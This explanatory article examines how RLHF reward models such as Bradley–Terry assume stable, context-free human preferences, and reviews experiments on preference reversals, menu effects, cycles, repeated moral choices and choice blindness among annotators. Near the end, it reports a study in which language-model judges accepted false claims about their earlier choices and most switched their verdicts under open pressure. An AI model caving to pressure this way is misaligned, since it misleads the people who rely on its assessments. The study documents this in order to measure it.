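# Context-dependent human judgment and preference learning

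## What does preference learning assume about human judgment?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their choices. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots and other AI systems on people's opinions of their output. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write a scoring rule. For example, no formula measures how good a short poem is, but most readers can say which of two poems they like better.

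To train a model on human judgments, developers need a theory of how people form them. Under the usual theory, each response has a fixed score, and each human judgment is a slightly unreliable measurement of it. Psychologists have found for decades that judgments also shift with the options available, the order of the questions and the way a question is divided into parts. How much of a problem this is for RLHF depends on what the method assumes, and some of its assumptions are much easier to drop than others.

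### How human feedback trains a model

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) divides the standard procedure into three steps. First, annotators, the people who judge AI outputs to produce training data, see a prompt with two candidate responses and pick the one they prefer. Developers then use these choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response to a prompt one number. Finally, they tune the language model to produce responses with high numbers, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point.

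Pairwise comparisons can also come from rankings. Annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine responses at a time, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses yielded 36 comparisons.

The reward model is usually a language model too, with an added layer that outputs a single number. During fitting, it scores both responses in a pair, and a formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability that an annotator prefers the first. This formula contains most of the assumptions about people. Developers adjust the model's parameters to maximize the probability of the choices that annotators actually made.

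### Random utility and the Bradley–Terry formula

The formula belongs to a family that psychologists and economists call random utility models. In these models, each option's utility is a random draw, and the person picks the option with the highest draw. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write the draw as a fixed score plus a random disturbance. The person picks response A over B when A's total is higher.

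The shape of the disturbance settles the rest. Suppose that the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. If A has score a and B has score b, the probability of preferring A is then

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

In the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, the probability that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the probability is 0.73. Scores of 101 and 100 give the same result. If A scores two points higher than B, the probability is 0.88, and if the scores are equal, it is 0.5.

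When A has a score of 1 and B has a score of 0, each recorded choice of A pushes the scores apart during fitting with a force of 0.27, and each choice of B pulls them together with a force of 0.73. The forces balance when annotators choose A 73 percent of the time. The reward model therefore turns how often annotators choose A into a distance between scores, regardless of why they choose it that often.

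The randomness in these choices can be explained in more than one way. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) describe a model in which each response has a true, fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias, and chance comes from which annotator happens to get the comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues describe another explanation, in which chance lies within a single person and the scores are multiplied by a "rationality coefficient" that represents that person's precision. A coefficient of 2 raises a choice probability of 0.73 to 0.88, and a coefficient of 0 makes both responses equally likely to be chosen. The two explanations can give the same probability for any one pair, so disagreement between people and inconsistency within a person can look identical in the data.

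### What the method takes for granted

A stable score means a response to a given prompt has the same value no matter who judges it or when. A summary that scores 1 on Monday morning still scores 1 on Friday afternoon, after the annotator has read two hundred others. Lambert traces this assumption to older reinforcement learning, where the reward for a given action in a given state is a fixed number. He says that human preferences drift with experience.

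Transitivity means that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the same person prefers C to A, the three choices form a preference cycle. Real choices vary from one occasion to the next, so researchers test versions of the rule that apply to probabilities. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006), a review of experiments on choice, defines two. Under weak stochastic transitivity, a person who chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time also chooses A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity has the same conditions, but requires the rate of choosing A over C to be at least as high as the higher of the other two rates. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter because it fixes the third rate exactly. If a person chooses A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time,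 they must choose A over C about 78 percent of the time.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) means that the relative odds of choosing between two options do not change when other options are added or removed. If annotators pick A twice as often as B from a pair, they must still pick A twice as often as B when response C is added. A menu effect is a change in preference between options caused by the other options shown. OpenAI relied on the absence of menu effects when it used the InstructGPT rankings, because it treated each of the 36 comparisons among nine responses as if the annotator had never seen the other seven.

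Regularity means that adding an option never raises the probability that people choose an existing one. If 40 percent of annotators pick A over B, adding C may lower A's share but cannot raise it to 45 percent.

Indifference to order means that the order of questions or options doesn't affect the answers. As Sun and colleagues point out, swapping the two responses in the Bradley–Terry formula flips the prediction. A response that wins 73 percent of the time on the left should therefore also win 73 percent of the time on the right. An order effect is any departure from this. For example, an annotator may favour whichever response is on the left, or may judge an answer less honest after a question about its accuracy than before it.

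Additivity means that judgments of a whole and of its parts fit together as probability theory requires. For example, an annotator might think an answer is 70 percent likely to be accurate, and would approve of it with probability 0.8 if it were accurate and 0.3 if it were not. By the law of total probability, the annotator should then approve with probability 0.65. By the conjunction rule, the annotator should not think the answer more likely to be both accurate and polite than to be accurate. A judgment that breaks either rule is non-additive. Additivity hardly matters when annotators only choose between A and B, but it begins to matter when developers split the question. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a 2022 proposal by Glaese and colleagues to do this by giving annotators several written rules and collecting a separate judgment on each. Anyone who combines those judgments into one verdict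 is assuming that splitting the question did not change them.

### Which assumptions belong to Bradley–Terry alone

Critics of Bradley–Terry often list its assumptions together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, lists transitivity, a single scalar reward, dependence on score differences alone, and independence across pairs, and says these assumptions often fail in practice. The list does not show which of these problems a better random utility model could fix.

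| Assumption | Bradley–Terry | Every random utility model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable score | One fixed number per response | One fixed distribution of utilities |
| Transitivity within each draw | Yes | Yes |
| Transitivity of majority choices | Yes | No |
| IIA | Yes | No |
| Regularity | Yes | Yes |
| Indifference to order | Yes | Yes, unless the modeller makes order an input |
| Additivity | Yes | Yes |

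IIA holds in models like Bradley–Terry, but not in all random utility models, because it depends on the disturbances being independent. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with three messages that guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If all three have equal scores, the many-option version of Bradley–Terry, which economists call the logit model, gives "dog" a probability of one half against "cat" alone, but one third once "feline" is added. This is absurd, because adding a synonym for "cat" should not change how many people prefer dogs. Suppose instead that half the population loves dogs and half loves cats, and that cat lovers choose at random between "cat" and "feline". Then "dog" keeps its probability of one half, and the other two get a quarter each. The odds of "dog" against "cat" have moved from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA, although nobody's taste has changed.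 This second model is still a random utility model, but its draws for "cat" and "feline" rise and fall together.

A similar mixture of people can produce a majority cycle. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, a 2010 article in *Frontiers in Psychology*, gives the classic case. One third of choices come from the ranking A, B, C, one third from B, C, A and one third from C, A, B. Two thirds of choices then favour A over B, two thirds favour B over C, and two thirds favour C over A. Each ranking is transitive, so a majority cycle does not show that any person has cyclic preferences. A single ranking can agree with at most two of these three majority preferences, so no mixture of rankings can push all three rates above two thirds.

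Allowing correlation between the random draws of utility cannot explain violations of regularity, the rule that adding a response to a list never makes an existing response more likely to be chosen. If a response has the highest utility in a list of four, it also has the highest utility in any shorter list drawn from those four that includes it. It therefore cannot be chosen more often from the longer list, provided that the distribution of the draws stays the same when the list grows. A modeller can let the distribution depend on the list, but without limits on that dependence, the model can fit any pattern of choices and so makes no predictions.

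In a random utility model, additivity rests on the assumption that the person is in a definite state at the moment of choice, with a definite ranking of the options. The probabilities represent how often each state occurs. Ordinary probability theory then applies to every answer, as long as asking one question does not change the state for the next. Quantum cognition drops the assumption of a definite state. It models judgment with the probability rules of quantum theory, but does not claim that the brain is a quantum device.

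Some of these assumptions matter more than others for training. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need not predict choice probabilities accurately, because a system that selects its best response only needs the responses in the right order. If so, methods that sample several responses and keep the top one do not need the exact logistic curve, though methods that weigh reward against a penalty also depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Both still need an order, which requires transitive preferences and stable scores. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) instead drops scores and estimates the preference probability for each pair directly, using what it calls a general preference model.

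### Noise, context and missing preferences

Objections to the standard picture of judgment tend to mix three claims that require different remedies: that judgments are noisy, that they depend systematically on context, and that no stable preference underlies them.

Researchers agree that human choices are noisy, and random utility models are designed to handle this noise. Strzalecki (2025) notes in *Stochastic Choice Theory* that people reverse a substantial share of their choices whether the trials are minutes or days apart. Rieskamp and colleagues estimate that people typically reverse about a quarter of their choices between gambles of roughly equal expected value. In one experiment in their review, 53 people made the same hundred choices between gambles in five sessions, for real money. They changed 11 percent of their choices between the first and second sessions, and still changed 9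 percent between the fourth and fifth. Only one person made the same choices in all of the last three sessions.

An annotator's choices can vary because of context as well as noise. Suppose an annotator picks the long answer A over the short answer B in 75 percent of trials. If the variation is noise, this rate implies a score gap of 1.1, and more trials will measure the gap more precisely. But the annotator may always prefer A early in a shift and always prefer B when tired, with three quarters of the trials coming early. Time of day then predicts every choice, but it is a hidden context, meaning that it affects the judgment but is not an input to the learned model. The 75 percent reflects the work schedule as much as the person, and collecting more data on the same schedule will only reproduce it.

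The annotator may also have no view about A and B, and click the upper button most of the time to finish sooner. If A was usually on top, this too can produce the 75 percent rate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, call such answers "non-attitudes", a term from survey research. They distinguish these from preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever considerations are prominent. A constructed preference still carries some information about what the person cares about, and the researchers accept that training on a 75 percent rate can be defensible when it arises because the weight given to legitimate considerations shifts. But they object that a random utility model cannot distinguish this case from a non-attitude, or from a response to mere wording or position.

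Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the next. A tired annotator still has a fairly stable preference once we specify the time of day. Lambert reports that some behavioural economists go much further and doubt that preferences exist except as a researcher's device for summarising habits, norms and duties. Using RLHF doesn't require settling that question. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the standard picture is a reasonable approximation when one response is plainly better than the other. They worry about value-laden and ambiguous comparisons. How much these problems affect real feedback is an empirical question.

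Whether reward learning should model how human judgment shifts with context, or keep treating the shifts as noise around a score, depends on three separate questions. The first is which model describes people best, which experiments on choice and judgment can test. The second is what a learner can recover from people's feedback, which also depends on the data, since different accounts of a person can predict the same choices. The third is what an AI system ought to learn from the feedback, which is partly a question of values. For example, a model that predicted annotators' tendency to favor the response on the left would describe them better than Bradley–Terry does, but hardly anyone would want a chatbot trained to exploit that tendency.

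## How do people's choices break these assumptions?

Psychologists and economists were testing the idea of a fixed score decades before anyone trained a chatbot on human feedback. They mostly used gambles, consumer goods and job candidates, because an experimenter can change one feature of these choices at a time. The best-known failures of indifference to order come from surveys, and those of additivity come from the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone. Choice experiments mainly test the other four assumptions: stable scores, transitivity, IIA and regularity.

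### Choosing and pricing

If each option has one score, people should put the higher price on whichever option they would choose. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), using pairs of gambles that paid about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

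In the first experiment, 173 students chose between a safer bet and a long shot in each of 12 pairs, with imaginary money. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Students picked the safer bet about half the time. When they did, they asked a higher price for the long shot in 83 percent of cases, and 127 of the 173 students did so every time. When they picked the long shot, they asked a higher price for the safer bet in only 6 percent of cases. These figures cover six pairs that had no bets in common, and the other six gave almost identical results.

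Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether random mistakes could explain this. They assumed that a person truly prefers the safer bet with probability p in both tasks and sometimes answers wrongly, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. Under this model, the frequencies of the four possible combinations of choice and price determine p(1 − p), whatever the error rates are. Their three experiments gave values between 0.27 and 0.32, but p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits.

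The reversals also occurred when people played for money. Fourteen students made every decision three times and heard their first two answers before giving a final one. When they chose the safer bet, they still set a higher selling price on the long shot 56 percent of the time. When they chose the long shot, they set a higher price on the safer bet only 11 percent of the time. This gap was smaller when people named the most they would pay to play a bet, because buyers overvalue long shots less than sellers do. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

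Their explanation is that people process the same bet differently in the two tasks. Someone setting a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downward, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this account. Differences in the amount to lose strongly affected which bet people chose, but had no such effect on their prices. The ratio between the two amounts to win affected the prices but not the choices.

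In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose a 35-in-36 chance of 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 points three times in a row. But by his third round of pricing, he valued the long shot at 550 points and the safer bet at 400. A trader could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safer bet, and buy the safer bet back for 400, gaining 150 points each time the cycle was repeated. The experimenters interviewed eleven students who had shown this kind of reversal. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about this kind of trade, and two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

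### Judging options together and apart

People can also reverse their preferences when the question stays the same. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996), students said what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary tended to offer more. The evidence for this second difference was weak on its own (p = 0.1), but the shift between seeing both dictionaries and seeing one was highly significant.

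*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a hiring study with clearer results. Students set salaries for one or both of two programmers. One had written 70 programs in a particular language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the more experienced one $33,200 on average and the other $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered an average of $26,800 to the more experienced one and $32,700 to the other.

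Hsee argues that some features are hard to judge in isolation. A student knows that 4.9 is a good grade average, but can't tell whether 70 programs is a lot until they see another candidate with 10. People therefore give these features more weight when they compare options.

To test this, Hsee had 202 students price two CD players. Player J had better sound, with a distortion rating of 0.003 percent, but held only 5 discs. Player S had a rating of 0.01 percent and held 20 discs. Students who weren't told the range of ratings on the market offered more for J when they saw both players ($228 against $204), but more for S when each saw only one ($256 against $212). Hsee told other students that ratings ran from 0.002 to 0.012 percent, and they offered more for J in both conditions.

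These experiments usually compare different groups, so they show that average valuations depend on which options people see, not that any individual changed their mind. Even so, the shift can be large enough to favour a plainly worse option. Hsee (1998) found that when each person saw only one set of dishes, people valued a set of 24 intact dishes more highly than a set with the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets.

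*Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a SIPS conference talk, reports a replication of this "less is better" effect with 403 people. The effect appeared in all three studies for which the talk lists effect sizes, though it was less than half its original size in one and larger than the original in another. Surprisingly, support was weaker for the obvious half of the result, that people prefer more when they can compare the options.

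### Adding a third option

Menu effects are harder to reconcile with the standard models because the task stays the same and only the list of options changes. Suppose headphones A score 60 out of 100 for sound and 40 for comfort, headphones B score 40 and 60, and buyers split evenly between them. The table uses invented shares to show three ways a third pair might change the split.

| Third option (sound, comfort) | Effect | Share of A | Share of B | Share of third option | Assumption broken |
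|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55, 35 | Attraction | 55% | 43% | 2% | Regularity and IIA |
| 80, 20 | Compromise | 45% | 30% | 25% | IIA |
| 62, 38 | Similarity | 27% | 48% | 25% | IIA |

In the attraction effect, the new option is worse than A in every respect but better than B in one. Hardly anyone chooses it, but it makes A look better. Huber, Payne and Puto reported the effect in 1982, in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky offered people a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36 percent took the pen. When they added a second, less attractive pen, 46 percent took the elegant one. In a random utility model with a fixed distribution of utilities, adding an option can't increase the share of people who choose an existing one.

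In the compromise effect, an option gains share relative to another when a new option makes it the middle choice. Simonson and Tversky also asked people to choose between two cameras priced at about $170 and $240, and half chose each. When another group could also choose a $470 camera, 57 percent chose the $240 model and 22 percent chose the $170 one. The ratio of the $240 camera's share to the $170 camera's rose from 1:1 to about 2.6:1, which violates IIA. The $240 camera's share also rose from 50 to 57 percent, but with roughly a hundred people in each group, that increase is too small to establish a violation of regularity.

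In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles, as "feline" did from "cat". Tversky explained this in *Elimination by Aspects* (1972) by proposing that a person picks a feature, such as good sound, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats the process until one option is left. Options that share most of their features, such as A and S, tend to survive or drop out together, so they divide the same supporters between them. Like the pet example, the effect counts against Bradley–Terry but not against random utility models in general.

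The attraction effect has the weakest replication record of the three. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, produced it when numbers described every feature of a product, but it usually vanished when people tasted a drink or saw a hotel room's quality in a photograph. Yang and Lynn (2014) rarely found it with realistic descriptions and pictures, and Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2021) found an effect of about zero in choices between films. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect should appear only if people notice that the decoy is worse and do not already have a strong preference. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it implies that the effect is absent from many ordinary choices.

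The attraction effect can still occur when options are shown as pictures. In *Not Just for Consumers*, Trueblood, Brown and colleagues (2013) found the attraction, similarity and compromise effects when they asked people which of several rectangles had the largest area. Spektor, Kellen and Hotaling (2018) then arranged the rectangles differently and found the opposite of the attraction effect, with the decoy making people less likely to choose the option it resembled. The compromise effect has held up better in realistic conditions. Lichters, Müller and colleagues (2016) found that it still occurred when people had to buy what they chose.

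### Cycles within one person

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce preference cycles. He built a chain of five gambles, from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Each step raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. Each gamble's card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were easy to overlook.

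Tversky expected people to ignore those small differences and take the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours, but to take the better odds when the gambles were far apart. He gave 18 Harvard students a short pretest and kept the eight who seemed to behave this way. Over five weekly sessions, each student then chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times. One student preferred the bigger prize in 75 to 85 percent of choices between neighbours, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15 percent of the time. By Tversky's test, five of the eight significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity.

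But just as a mixture of people can produce a majority cycle, so can one person whose transitive ranking changes from day to day. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, worked out what this explanation permits. If P(x,y) is the rate at which a person chooses x over y, then any mixture of rankings must satisfy

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1

A person who chooses x over y 90 percent of the time, and y over z 90 percent of the time, must therefore choose x over z at least 80 percent of the time. Six of Tversky's eight students broke this rule in the raw data. But once Regenwetter and colleagues allowed for chance variation in 20 choices per pair, only one student clearly broke it, and another was borderline. They also pointed out that in 1985 Iverson and Falmagne had found a statistical error in Tversky's original test. With the error corrected, only one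 of the violations he had reported remained significant.

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using updated prizes and two more sets of gambles. One student significantly broke the rule in two of the three sets. The other 17 students' choices were compatible with rankings that vary but never contain a cycle.

Choice rates can be compatible with transitive preferences even when a person's preferences are often cyclic. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives the example of a person who is in one cycle a third of the time, in the reverse cycle another third, and has a proper ranking for the rest. The two cycles cancel out in the choice rates, so the person passes both Tversky's test and the 2011 test. Errors can also make someone with a single fixed ranking fail the 2011 test, for example if they make mistakes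 10 percent of the time on two of the comparisons and 30 percent of the time on the third.

Birnbaum's remedy is to ask each question twice in a session. He counts a difference between the two answers as an error, while a lasting change between sessions may be a change of preference. His experiment used sets of gambles in which each is likely to beat the next and the last is likely to beat the first, as in rock, paper, scissors. If the three prizes in each gamble are equally likely, for example, (15, 15, 3) usually beats (10, 10, 10), which usually beats (27, 5, 5), which beats (15, 15, 3) five times in nine. Over 30 sessions, 7 of 22 people showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Fourteen showed evidence that their preferences changed, so Regenwetter and colleagues were right that people's rankings vary, even if that does not explain every cycle.

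Response times offer another way to separate real cycles from noise. People answer slowly when they are nearly indifferent, which is also when they make the most mistakes, so cycles produced by mistakes should contain slow choices. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) examined two existing data sets and found that 54 percent of the apparent cycles in one, and 90 percent in the other, consisted entirely of fast choices. Using a stricter method that makes few assumptions about the noise, they also found a substantial number of cycles that no transitive model could explain.

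Researchers still dispute whether Tversky's own result replicates. *Risky decision making* counts the 2011 experiment among the failed replications. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) report that a model with cycles fits four of the experiment's 18 participants well. They also note that, across Tversky's data and four replications, earlier analyses found strong evidence against varying transitive rankings for about a quarter of participants. These results suggest that a minority of people have cyclic preferences, though most of the evidence comes from gambles that researchers designed to produce cycles.

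### Do people construct their preferences?

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, concluded from results like these that people often have no ready-made value to report and work one out when someone asks, so that the method of asking helps determine the answer. This would explain why pricing and choosing give conflicting results even when people are careful and have money at stake.

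On its own, the idea that people construct their preferences is too loose, because it is consistent with any preference. Query theory makes it more precise. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007), in *Aspects of Endowment*, propose that people value something by asking themselves a series of questions, such as "Why keep this mug?" and "Why take the money?", and answering them one at a time. The reasons that come to mind first make opposing reasons harder to recall, so the first question has more influence.

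They applied this theory to the endowment effect, in which owners ask more for an object than other people would pay for it. Owners of a mug tended to begin with reasons to keep it, and non-owners with reasons to keep their money. When the experimenters made people list their reasons in the opposite order, the gap in valuations largely disappeared. This supports the theory because the experiment directly changed the supposed cause, the order of the reasons, though participants may also have taken the instructions as a hint about which reasons the experimenters considered important.

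The economist Charles Plott offered a different interpretation in 1996, the discovered preference hypothesis. According to Plott, people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them. Anomalies in the laboratory would then arise because the tasks are unfamiliar. John List's *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003) supports this. At a market for sports memorabilia, List gave people one of two items of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Inexperienced traders mostly kept what they had. Experienced traders swapped about half the time, as expected if ownership made no difference to them.

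Hsee's CD player study is further evidence of this, since one sentence about the normal range of distortion ratings removed the reversal. However, the reversals among casino patrons suggest that familiarity does not always prevent them. A person can also have both stable and constructed preferences. Someone who has drunk coffee every morning for years may know exactly how they like it and still have no settled price for a gamble or a music dictionary. The stable-score assumption is therefore safest where people know both the options and the scale they are using to judge them.

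### How strong is the evidence?

Some well-known reversals have not replicated consistently. In 1993 Shafir reported that people both choose and reject options with striking good and bad features more often than other options. A close replication with 1,026 people, reported in *Accentuation and compatibility*, found an average effect very close to zero. Distinction bias, a proposed effect related to Hsee's reversal, is the tendency of people comparing two outcomes to overestimate how differently the outcomes will make them feel. The *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications records a mixed result.

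| Effect | Strength of evidence | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and pricing reverse | Very strong | Simple noise cannot explain it, and it survives real stakes |
| Joint and separate evaluation reverse | Strong | It replicates, and information about the scale can remove it |
| Compromise | Fairly strong | It appears in real purchases as well as hypothetical ones |
| Similarity | Fairly strong | Different methods find it, and ordinary substitution explains it |
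| Attraction | Strong for numerical descriptions, weak elsewhere | It often vanishes with pictures, tastes and familiar products |
| Cycles within one person | Moderate, for a minority of people | Newer methods find them, but mostly in specially designed gambles |

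## Is feedback on AI outputs stable enough to learn from?

Annotators read two AI answers, often on a subject they know little about, and pick one. We can't tell from most feedback datasets whether an annotator would make the same choice again because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, developers rarely ask the same person about the same response twice.

An annotator who judges the same pair differently on two occasions may be choosing partly at random, may be reacting to something that changed in between, or may have changed their mind. Random errors do the least harm to a Bradley–Terry model. Suppose annotators choose A over B 73 percent of the time, which implies a score gap of 1, and a software fault then reverses a random fifth of their labels. The recorded rate falls to 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.64, and the gap shrinks to 0.57, but A still scores higher. A context effect can make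 B score higher. If people have changed their minds, the old labels describe a preference they no longer have.

### When people answer the same question again

The best measurements of stability over time come from moral choices rather than chatbot answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient's description listed eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. People judged 60 pairs per session in up to five sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new random order each time. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the analysis covers the 404 who passed the attention checks and gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

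On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Two answers from the same person about the same pair differ more often than this. For example, someone who gives their less usual answer 20 percent of the time, at random, will give two different answers 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

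*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same group, used up to ten sessions and included some pairs on which almost everyone agreed. In its second experiment, which recruited 82 people, participants gave their usual answer to those easy pairs at least 99 percent of the time. One hard pair split the answers 53 to 47, yet the average person still gave their usual answer 86 percent of the time. Someone with no view who flipped a coin would manage about 59 percent over 20 repetitions, so the near-even split came mainly from people with opposite and fairly steady views. Accidental clicks explain little of the remaining instability, since the second experiment asked people to confirm every choice and they went back in fewer than 2 percent of trials.

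Keswani and colleagues also looked for signs that people had changed how they decide. They fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Steady random noise would not make agreement fall with time, so this suggests some real change. They also trained a model on each person's choices in one session and tested it on later ones. For the 153 least stable people, errors grew with time in three of four tests. Real change would produce this pattern, but so would growing carelessness.

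The reasons for change are harder to establish. The 147 most stable people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or have worked out what mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Among the least stable people, the weight given to each feature changed a lot from session to session. But the researchers estimated those weights from only 60 choices at a time, so noisy answers would change the estimates even if the person's values stayed fixed.

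People whose choices were less stable were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on each person's choices, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Some of those errors are unavoidable because no model can reliably predict choices made at random.

The evidence on repeated judgments of AI outputs is thinner. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses out of 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where someone scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the cases do not show how common inconsistency is. They also report that 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs (20 percent) received scores at least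 15 points apart. But the two responses were not identical in about half of these 136 pairs, so some of the differences may have been deserved.

### Defending a choice they did not make

In a 2005 experiment, psychologists asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one. People noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether it also affects people who judge AI responses.

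Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. After half of the comparisons, participants explained their choice on a page that was supposed to show only the response they had picked. Four times per person, it showed the rejected response instead. Participants pointed this out in 9 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never did. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

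The experiment shows that the reasons people give can depend on what is in front of them, but it does not show that their choices were random. The swap came after the choice, so it could not have affected it, and nobody had to choose again. Participants may have had good reasons for their original choices and then forgotten which text they had chosen, or trusted that the page showed the right one. About 40 percent showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some explanations also fitted the original response better than the one on the page. For developers who ask annotators for written explanations, a confident explanation is not proof of a firm preference.

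Using language models as judges may not avoid the problem. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between responses, then falsely told them they had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six did so 4 to 33 percent of the time. The models could still read their earlier answers, so the test mostly measured whether they checked the transcript. When the first answer contained only a label and no reasoning, acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5 to 51.7 percent.

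Most of the models did much worse under open pressure. Wu correctly stated which response each model had chosen, but said the other was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median model changed its choice in 91 percent of cases. Many of the models were small or are now old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, so current judges may behave differently. Still, models' judgments can also depend on context, though in different ways from people's.

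### Rating one response or comparing two

Lichtenstein and Slovic found that the prices people put on gambles often contradicted their choices between them. Annotators face similar tasks when developers ask them to rate responses one at a time or to compare two. Lambert says developers usually train on comparisons, although some also collect ratings.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen workers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the two responses in each pair and could call them equal. The researchers pooled three workers' answers on each item and found that the ratings and comparisons did not match for 59.4 percent of pairs.

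That figure overstates the conflict. In most of these cases, one method produced a tie and the other did not. The two methods favoured opposite responses in only 14.2 percent of pairs. Ratings often tie because a seven-point scale cannot separate two responses that both deserve a 6. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset from Nvidia, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

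Disagreement between people accounts for much of the rest. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one worker agreed with the pooled verdict of three others on the same comparison. The agreement was 62.7 percent, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, their pooled ratings and pooled comparisons agreed about 63 percent of the time, so changing the method produced about as much disagreement as changing the annotator. The method may still have an effect, because two pooled verdicts should agree more often than one person agrees with a pooled verdict.

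Bansal and colleagues' training experiment is better evidence that the feedback method matters. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People then compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. The comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1 percent of the time, the rating-trained model's picks 39.2 percent, and randomly picked responses 33.9 percent. When people instead rated each response separately, the lead disappeared, and the comparison-trained model gained 4.3 points over random picking while the rating-trained model gained 5.0. This looks like systematic context dependence, since people seem to favor different qualities in the two tasks. However, the 0.7-point difference under ratings is too small to show that the order reversed.

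### Position, sequence and wording

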